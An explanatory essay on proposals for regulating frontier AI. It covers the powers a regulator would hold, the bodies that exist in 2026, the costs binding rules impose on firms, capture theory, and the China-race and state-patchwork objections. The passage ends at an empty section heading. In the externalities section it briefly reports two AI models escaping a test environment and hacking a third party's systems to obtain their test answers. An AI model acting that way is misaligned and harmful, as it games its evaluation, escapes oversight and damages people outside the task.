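# Industry opposition to regulators of frontier AI: who would pay for them, who would appoint them, and why large firms resist binding rules

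## What would a regulator of frontier AI be, and what exists now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks in many fields, unlike a tool made for one job such as reading X-rays. Training one at the frontier takes so much computing power that few companies try. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six American companies that signed safety promises at the White House in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. China has several developers close behind. One of them, Moonshot, unveiled a model in July 2026 that programmers ranked above the then leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in a blind coding comparison, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Laws that single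 out these "frontier developers" usually do so by the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or test results.

Since about 2023, governments have debated whether a public body should regulate frontier AI companies. The companies have opposed some proposals and written others themselves. Their responses are easier to understand with a strict definition of "regulator" and a precise account of what each company objects to.

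A regulator is a public body with legal powers over firms. The most important are the powers to make rules, demand information, inspect firms, fine them for breaches, and block or withdraw a product. The rules are binding constraints, meaning that a firm must follow them even when it would rather not, because the regulator can penalise or stop a firm that breaks them.

The European Union's AI Act contains versions of all five and shows how they work in sequence. Under Article 91, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs. The request must give a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Commission suspects a risk on a European scale, Article 92 allows officials or outside experts to test the model and ask for access to it, including its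 source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a company with sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

The Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A medicines regulator, by contrast, keeps a drug off the market until it has approved it. Proposals for AI often include a step in that direction, pre-release review, in which someone outside the company tests a model before users get it. Such a review doesn't necessarily include the power to block a release, and much of the dispute is about whether it should.

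### Four things a firm may oppose

A company that "opposes regulation" may object to the regulator's existence, its power to block a model, its source of funding, or who controls it. In practice, a company may raise some of these objections and not others, and it can concede one point to win another.

The heads of three leading developers published different proposals for a regulator in 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, with power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that an industry pays for it and it makes and enforces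 that industry's rules under the supervision of a public agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

None of the three objected to an overseer, but they differed over its power to block releases. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Hassabis's plan would have companies hand over models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. A company could support that plan in good faith and still oppose Amodei's, because it could withdraw from Hassabis's during the first few years.

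The third dispute is over money. A firm may oppose a levy, a compulsory charge on regulated firms to fund their regulator, because of the cost, or it may favor one because paying may bring influence over the regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' essay likens an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated.

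Finally, control means who appoints a regulator's leaders, who can dismiss them, and where they used to work. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The essay nonetheless reports a concern about "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board's attention shifts accordingly. A company that fails to prevent a regulator from being created can still try to influence who runs it, with far fewer people watching.

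### Externalities, collective action and capture

The usual economic case for a regulator starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is the textbook case. An example involving AI came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the hidden answers to their own test. The Next Web reported the next week that Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though OpenAI had chosen the safeguards.

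Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. Society as a whole would gain $20 million from the safeguard, but the developer would lose $5 million by installing it, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not install it. A regulator can require the safeguard. Courts can also make the developer bear some of the cost of the harm by awarding damages, but they act only after the harm has happened, and no company can pay more than it owns.

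A rule can benefit the public more than it costs companies and still not be adopted. Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest do not automatically act on it, because each of them enjoys the result whether or not they helped to win it. This collective action problem affects large groups with small individual stakes much more than small groups with large ones. Suppose a rule would cost six companies $100 million a year each and save 300 million people $3 a year each. The public would gain $900 million a year and the companies would lose $600 million. But each company has reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anybody will write to a legislator over $3.

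Olson's argument also applies within the industry. Each developer might prefer that all of them test for longer before release, but any developer that does so alone gives its rivals a head start. Only a rule that binds all of them solves this problem. This is one legitimate reason for a company to ask for a regulator, but its motive is hard to judge from the request, because a company that wanted a regulator it could control would ask in much the same words.

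In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can give companies benefits they cannot secure themselves, above all protection from new competitors, and the industry provides votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. Another was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. This pattern is better explained by a contest between interests than by concern for road surfaces alone.

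In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines over the objections of most of the big carriers, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed a few years later. If the industry had captured its regulator, it should have been able to keep it. The theory's "as a rule" therefore seems too strong, though industries can capture their regulators.

Regulatory capture, the broader name for the outcome Stigler had in mind, occurs when rules or a regulator come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. It can happen without firms buying influence, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or just spend all their time with them. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, government investigators found that staff at the American agency that regulated offshore drilling had accepted gifts from the oil companies they oversaw. A regulator of AI would be vulnerable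 mostly because it would depend on companies for knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations' essay points out that the people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work in the private sector, and that outside testers get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

Capturing a regulator differs from preventing one. A company prevents a regulator by getting a bill killed, or weakened until the new body can only advise, and the evidence is in lobbying records, campaign spending and failed bills. Capture happens later, in an agency's rules, appointments and decisions, and may take years to show. Stigler's theory explains capture well but prevention poorly, since an industry that expects to control its regulator has little reason to oppose creating one. Where no regulator exists, as in Washington, capture can only be a risk in proposed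 designs. Axios reports one such fear, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no federal regulator of frontier AI. It has a voluntary accord, signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each signatory has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

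The US government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) notes that NIST builds consensus standards and does not regulate. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST stepped in (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November, *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (Euronews, 2026) reported that critics feared CAISI, by then closer to the White House, might soften its findings to suit the industry.

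The US government can already block a frontier model, but it does so without the published standards or procedure a regulator would have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The department lifted the directive before the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. This account comes from Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news report that calls the directive unclear. Axios counts a second improvised intervention that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

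The European Union comes closest to having a regulator. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when those powers took effect. The Office is not independent of the EU's executive, the European Commission. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* put it inside one of the Commission's own departments, resourced it with existing staff and money from an EU spending programme, and gave it the job of promoting AI in Europe as well as policing it. The Decision does not specify who appoints the Office's head, but the Commission approved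 the first appointments in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise in frontier AI but no regulatory powers. Set up in 2023, it tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. It is a research organisation inside a government department, run by de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A House of Commons committee said in November that the institute "is not a regulator". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists, among the gaps in British law, the lack of any statutory power to get access to models or to halt their deployment. The institute therefore relies on goodwill for access, which it lost that autumn when the White House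 asked American developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their reviews. It got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

None of the bodies in the table below is funded by a levy, and either the government of the day or the audited company chose the head of each.

| Body | Can it block a model? | Who pays for it? | Who appoints its head? |
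|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No | Federal budget | The administration; post vacant in November 2026 |
| Commerce Department (United States) | In effect, through export controls | Federal budget | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | The company under audit | The company chooses the auditor |
| AI Office (European Union) | Not before release; the Commission can request withdrawal and fine a refusal | EU budget | The European Commission |
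| AI Security Institute (Britain) | No | National budget | The government |

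## What does a large AI firm lose when a regulator can bind it?

The closest real example of a binding decision is the export-control directive that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. The controls covered only foreign nationals, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Semafor reported that many Anthropic staff went to Washington to resolve the matter, with a stock-market flotation approaching and a key product off sale. A regulator with published procedures would be more predictable, but it could still impose the same loss and would add routine costs.

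### Six kinds of cost

The most obvious cost is delay. While a finished model is under review, the company earns nothing from it and still has to pay most of its bills, and rivals may catch up. SpaceX, which owns xAI, must pay for some computing capacity under multi-year contracts whether or not it uses it, according to its *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement for its public share offering. Companies with more revenue lose more money to a delay, but a start-up may run out of money before the review ends.

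A refusal can cost a company everything it spent on training the model, unless it can fix the fault and apply again. If a company expects a model to earn $20 billion, even a 5% chance of refusal reduces the expected return by $1 billion. The June directive had a similar effect. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) observed that a company's future revenue becomes harder to project once a government can remove its most valuable product from much of the market. Companies that the government has not acted against may also hold back. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. Exposure to refusal depends more on a company's range of products than on its size. Google can rely on advertising revenue while a model is under review, but Anthropic sells little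 besides access to its models.

A large AI firm could also lose control of its secrets. Inspectors may want to see its source code, training methods and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored theft and that outsiders already try to copy its models by querying them systematically. Each additional person with access gives a thief another way in. The company with the largest technical lead has the most to lose if its secrets leak.

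Compliance staff are the cost that most clearly burdens small companies. Suppose documentation, testing and lawyers cost any developer $20 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that pace, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. Laws that apply only above a threshold of revenue or computing power spare most start-ups this cost, but broader laws do not. An opinion piece from the FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported launch delays and a third said they had removed features to comply with rules. The survey relies on the companies' own accounts, and few of the respondents can have been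 frontier developers.

A regulator adds to a company's liability because it can fine the company and its findings can help injured people sue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion. SpaceX warned that inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok chatbot could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of some markets, which it said had happened before, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Larger companies face more liability because percentage fines rise with turnover and claimants pursue defendants who can pay. A start-up with $50 million in the bank can lose no more than that, whatever damage it causes.

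The last cost, a lower valuation, may be the largest. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect and the yearly return they demand for bearing risk. In the simplest textbook model, a company's value equals next year's profit divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. A company that expects a profit of $20 billion, growing at 8% a year, is worth $1 trillion if investors require 10%. If fear of regulators leads them to require 10.5%, its value falls by $200 billion, to $800 billion, before any regulator has acted. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, gives some support for this mechanism. Shen measures companies' exposure to AI from transcripts of their calls with analysts and argues that uncertainty about AI rules raises the return investors require. Shen also reports that the opportunities AI offers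 push the required return down, so the net effect on a given company could go either way.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires a 60-day review before a model's release, and the wait costs the developer $2 billion in profit. The review cuts the model's chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The developer could pay at most $100 billion in damages before going bankrupt.

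The review lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. This is worth $5 billion to society (0.5% of $1 trillion in harm) but only $0.5 billion to the developer (0.5% of $100 billion), because others would bear the remaining $900 billion of harm. If the developer's $2 billion in lost profit also counts as a loss to society, society has a net gain of $3 billion and the developer a net loss of $1.5 billion. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore oppose a rule that benefits society.

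Let *r* be the reduction in the chance of disaster, *H* the harm, *A* the most the developer could lose, and *C* the profit lost to the review. Society gains when *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, but the developer gains only when *r* × *A* is greater than *C*. Their interests conflict when *C* is between *r* × *A* and *r* × *H*, which here is between $0.5 billion and $5 billion.

The numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse either half of the result. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

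| Assumption changed | Society's net gain | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$3 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| The review takes 15 days and costs $0.5 billion | +$4.5 billion | 0 |
| The review cuts the risk by a tenth instead of a half | −$1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| The initial chance of disaster is 0.1% | −$1.5 billion | −$1.95 billion |
| Waiting also costs the model's users $4 billion | −$1 billion | −$1.5 billion |
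| The initial chance of disaster is 10% | +$48 billion | +$3 billion |
| The developer could lose $965 billion | +$3 billion | +$2.8 billion |

Three of these changes turn the review into a loss for society, and in those cases the developer is right to object. The quality of the review matters most. With $1 trillion of harm at stake, a review must remove a fifth of the danger to break even. At $10 trillion, removing a fiftieth would be enough. The cost to users also deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a delayed model might find software flaws or help with medical research. If rivals pick up some of the lost sales, that part of the $2 billion only changes hands, and society loses less than the table assumes. If the rule makes every rival wait as well, the developer's own loss also shrinks.

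The last row of the table raises the question of how much a developer can lose. The $100 billion in the example is close to the cash that Anthropic holds, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. But a company's owners can also lose the value of the company itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a disaster would wipe that out, the owners should want the review even without a rule. They break even at a loss of $400 billion, or about two-fifths of the valuation. The standard result, in which the developer resists, therefore holds only if the company would keep most of its value after a catastrophe, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to its model.

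Insurance could in principle close the gap. An insurer that covered the full $1 trillion would charge about $5 billion less for a model that had passed the review. The developer would then pay $2 billion to save $5 billion. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

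### How much money is at stake

A 60-day delay could plausibly cost a company of Anthropic's size $2 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $11 billion in revenue in 60 days. If a new model accounted for a little under a fifth of that, and the company's costs did not fall during the delay, it would lose $2 billion. Costs would probably not fall by much, because Anthropic has commitments to buy computing power that Mowshowitz estimates at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annual revenue and six times its cash. Its adjusted operating profit for the quarter was about $1.8 billion, an 11% margin, so one such delay could wipe out a quarter's earnings.

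The company can pay these bills only if it keeps growing. Its revenue rose by 45% in those three months, which Mowshowitz treats as a disappointing quarter. Its competitors have similar amounts at stake. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* reports that SpaceX was preparing to go public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. SpaceX's own filing shows debts of $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. Much of SpaceX's value lies in rockets and satellites, so its valuation is a poor measure of what a rule on AI could cost it.

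### What companies tell investors about regulation

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, cover risks, by Nolan's count, and several of those risks concern governments. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and expand faster. It also warned that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes an earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters saw. In it, the company said it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" because the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon had designated it a security risk.

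Anthropic also warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The events of 2026 make this fear plausible. It is about who controls a regulator, so a company could hold it and still accept that a regulator should exist.

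In its first public S-1, in May, SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as sources of risk for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). In the amended filing, SpaceX added that the opening of a government inquiry could hurt its share price, whatever the outcome. If so, a regulator with only the power to investigate could still cost a listed company money.

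Such filings are weak evidence of how large a risk is. American law requires companies to list what might go wrong, and a long list protects them from investor lawsuits, so a listed risk may not be likely. The lists do show which government actions the companies' lawyers thought worth disclosing, and that the companies expect losses from the absence of effective safeguards. Anthropic conceded in the same filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported.

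### How share prices have moved

Binding rules may give some companies an advantage over their rivals as well as imposing costs. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, investors seem to have expected companies used to European rules to cope better than their rivals. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines the proposal with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that general market movements would predict. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring in AI earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies with earlier experience of compliance, and neither size nor lobbying explained it.

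The paper compares companies with one another, so the proposal may still have lowered the value of all of them. The 2021 draft also contained no rules for general-purpose models; the EU added those later. The paper does show that a rule can move value between competitors, which gives some companies a reason to welcome it.

Italy's data protection authority took a harsher step on 31 March 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT. Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and during the ban. Italian companies that were more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of their study. Most of these companies stood to use AI rather than make it. The finding therefore applies to the row of the table in which waiting costs users money, and suggests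 that such costs can be large when a regulator removes a product without notice. Neither study measures the effect of a binding rule on OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time.

### Later harms and scattered victims

Investors count a dollar of damages as less than a dollar of lost profit, because the damages come later. The worked example treats the two as equal. Suppose the disaster would happen ten years after release and investors require a return of 15% a year. A payment of $100 billion in ten years is then worth about $25 billion today, and the benefit of the review to the developer falls from $0.5 billion to about $0.12 billion. The delay still costs $2 billion, because the developer loses that money in the current quarter. An investor who plans to sell within two years has even less reason to care about the damages, unless buyers will pay less for a company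 that has taken the risk.

This pressure is strongest on a company that needs to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh other interests against its shareholders' profits. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. Managers who believe that will see a 60-day wait as a major setback, even if they care a good deal about the harm.

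Olson's collective action problem applies here too. In the example, one company saves $1.5 billion if the rule fails, while the $5 billion of expected harm comes to about 60 cents for each person in the world. The victims of a future disaster also cannot organise, because they don't know who they are. They are less well informed than shareholders too, since securities law requires a company to warn the people who buy its shares, and the wider public has no equivalent right. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, contrasts the length of the filing's warnings to investors with how little it says about risks to everyone else, and argues for a second prospectus written for the public.

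### Why similar firms take different positions

Costs alone don't explain companies' positions on regulation, since companies in the same business take different ones. 24/7 Wall St. noted that Anthropic had called for stronger government oversight of AI in the same week that the June directive hit it. Anthropic had at least as much to lose as its rivals, since it has no advertising or satellite business to fall back on.

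Who controls each company may explain part of the difference. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally elect a majority of its board, and a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little power to make the company maximise its profits, which leaves its leaders free to support a costly rule but doesn't explain why they would want to.

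Beliefs about risk explain more. The developer in the example opposes the review if the initial chance of disaster is 1%, but supports it on purely financial grounds if the chance is above 4%. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate cannot be used directly in the table, because it covers AI as a whole rather than a single release, and because no company would be left to pay damages. Still, an executive who holds such a view has non-financial reasons to want a regulator. Another executive with the same costs but a much lower estimate would sincerely regard the same regulator as a waste of money. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere low estimate from a convenient one, because both lead the company to oppose the rule.

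## How strong are the firms' objections to a regulator?

The firms' objections to a regulator need testing against evidence, because an argument can suit a company's interests and still be right. Much of the public case against a regulator comes from investors, trade groups and presidential advisers, while the frontier developers disagree among themselves. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for federal rules have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some of the objections would apply to any regulator, and others only to one that is slow, underfunded or badly designed.

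### Queues and the race with China

David Sacks made the best-known version of this argument in August. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He argued that models would queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Earlier in the year he had warned against an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, and put the American lead at six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

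That estimate is reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The two findings are partly compatible, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. But Stanford reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while every leading model on Epoch's index has been American.

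Whether a review would use up this lead depends on how long the review takes. The table compares four possible review lengths with Epoch's average and minimum gaps. The airliner figure, for the Douglas DC-9 in 1965, is the shortest on a chart that the Lyncean Group reproduces. The medicines figure comes from Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

| Length of review | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
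|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the most in Demis Hassabis's proposal) | A seventh | A quarter |
| 60 days (the earlier worked example) | Over a quarter | Half |
| 205 days (the DC-9) | Nearly all | More than all |
| 11.7 months (median for new American medicines, 2024) | More than all | More than all |

A review as long as the FDA's would therefore do what Sacks fears. A 30-day review would shorten the American lead much less. If every American model came out 30 days later, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to six months and stay there, provided that developers kept working on the next model while they waited. A rule that also stopped them from using the new model in their own research would slow them more.

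A queue is worse than a fixed delay because it can grow. Suppose eight companies each submit four models a year and one team of examiners needs a month per model. Three teams can finish 36 reviews a year, enough to keep up with the 32 submissions. Two teams can finish only 24, so the backlog grows by eight models a year. After three years it reaches 24 models, and a new submission waits a year for its one-month review to begin.

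The FDA's history suggests that deadlines and money can shorten waits for approval. In the late 1980s new drugs usually waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for committing to deadlines, and waits fell. The FDA's drugs centre met its review goals 96% of the time in 2025, according to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*. But PharmaVoice reported that, in a year of mass layoffs, analysts at RBC Capital Markets found the agency had missed 11% of its deadlines by late November, up from the usual rate of about 4%. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they count different applications, but the analysts' figure suggests that a regulator needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. A law could let a company release its model whenever the regulator ran late, but then an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models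 through.

Some long waits are also caused by faults in the product, which certification is meant to catch. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* lists three long-delayed Boeing airliners, two of which have had problems with their engine de-icing systems.

The claim that China accepts no constraints is too strong. Kahn notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones, and since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. But those rules mostly concern political content, so they are poor evidence that China would delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the two countries should agree to slow down. Such an agreement would answer the objection if China signed and the United States could check compliance.

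The United States also reviews models already. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework for frontier models that the administration finalised in August, but did not publish, is voluntary "in name only". If so, Sacks's objection applies to current policy too, and a regulator with published deadlines might be quicker. Even a punctual review would take about a month under any design. How much that delay matters depends on how much more a seven-month lead is worth than a six-month one.

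### Fifty sets of state rules

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) reports that Sacks also complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions", which would be hardest on small companies. The number of bills seems to support his complaint. State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

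Most bills fail, though, and most of those that pass place no duties on AI companies. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, and that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden examined, 33 laws from 12 states regulated developers or the businesses that use their systems. Other counts of the laws enacted in 2025 are higher, presumably because their definitions of an AI law are broader, but they are still far below the number of bills. Goodwin's article gives 150, and an analysis by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) gives 219.

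The laws on frontier AI are also alike. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have essentially the same scope. New York then amended its law to bring it even closer to California's, effective January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six state bills with European and voluntary rules and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

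State laws still differ. According to CSIS, New York generally requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. But a developer can comply in all three states by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an outside auditor. Meeting the strictest rule in each area costs much less than running fifty separate systems.

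Small companies that make chatbots have better grounds for this complaint. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Oregon lets individuals sue, and Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI for certain kinds of conversation and emotional support. A start-up with users in both states faces a real legal problem, but that problem has little to do with frontier models.

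The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is, at most, an objection to having many regulators. A single national regulator would resolve it if Congress also overrode the state laws. A company that makes this complaint while opposing any national regulator is in effect asking for no rules.

### Whether government can judge a model

The doubts about competence have better evidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, test results come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate describes a model on one day although its developer keeps changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that no standardised external audits exist to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Those plans also rarely set numerical limits on risk like those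 used in aviation and nuclear power.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, raises the deeper objection that a model may be the wrong thing to examine. Much of the protection now comes from filters and monitoring that companies build around a model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also still needs dangerous materials, which governments can control directly. On this view, a regulator could test a model thoroughly and learn little about how much harm the model would do.

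Staff are scarce too, as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit suggests. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, allows for a shortage outside government as well. CSIS reports that under the code, a developer may skip outside evaluation if it cannot find adequate experts. Established regulators have the same difficulty. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 Max to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

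Better funding would solve part of this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build expertise if it pays for it. But money can't quickly produce a science of measuring the danger, and developers lack that science too. A company that says nobody can measure the danger cannot also be confident that its model is safe. The dispute is then about whether developers should accept delays or the public should accept the risk while the danger remains uncertain.

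Whether a crude test is worth having depends, as with the 60-day review, on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Each false alarm costs $2 billion, each dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of harm, and the tests themselves are free. If one model in 100 is dangerous, then for every 100 models the test prevents $800 billion of expected harm and causes about $20 billion of needless delay. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 models it still prevents $800 billion but causes about $2 trillion of delay. The test breaks even when about one model in 4,000 is dangerous.

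Poor measurement is mainly an argument against letting a regulator block models, since that requires a judgment about each one. A regulator doesn't need settled methods for assessing models to collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers or check how well a company guards its model weights. It could start with those powers and gain the power to block once its tests had proved reliable, though a serious accident could happen before then.

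### Start-ups and open-weight developers

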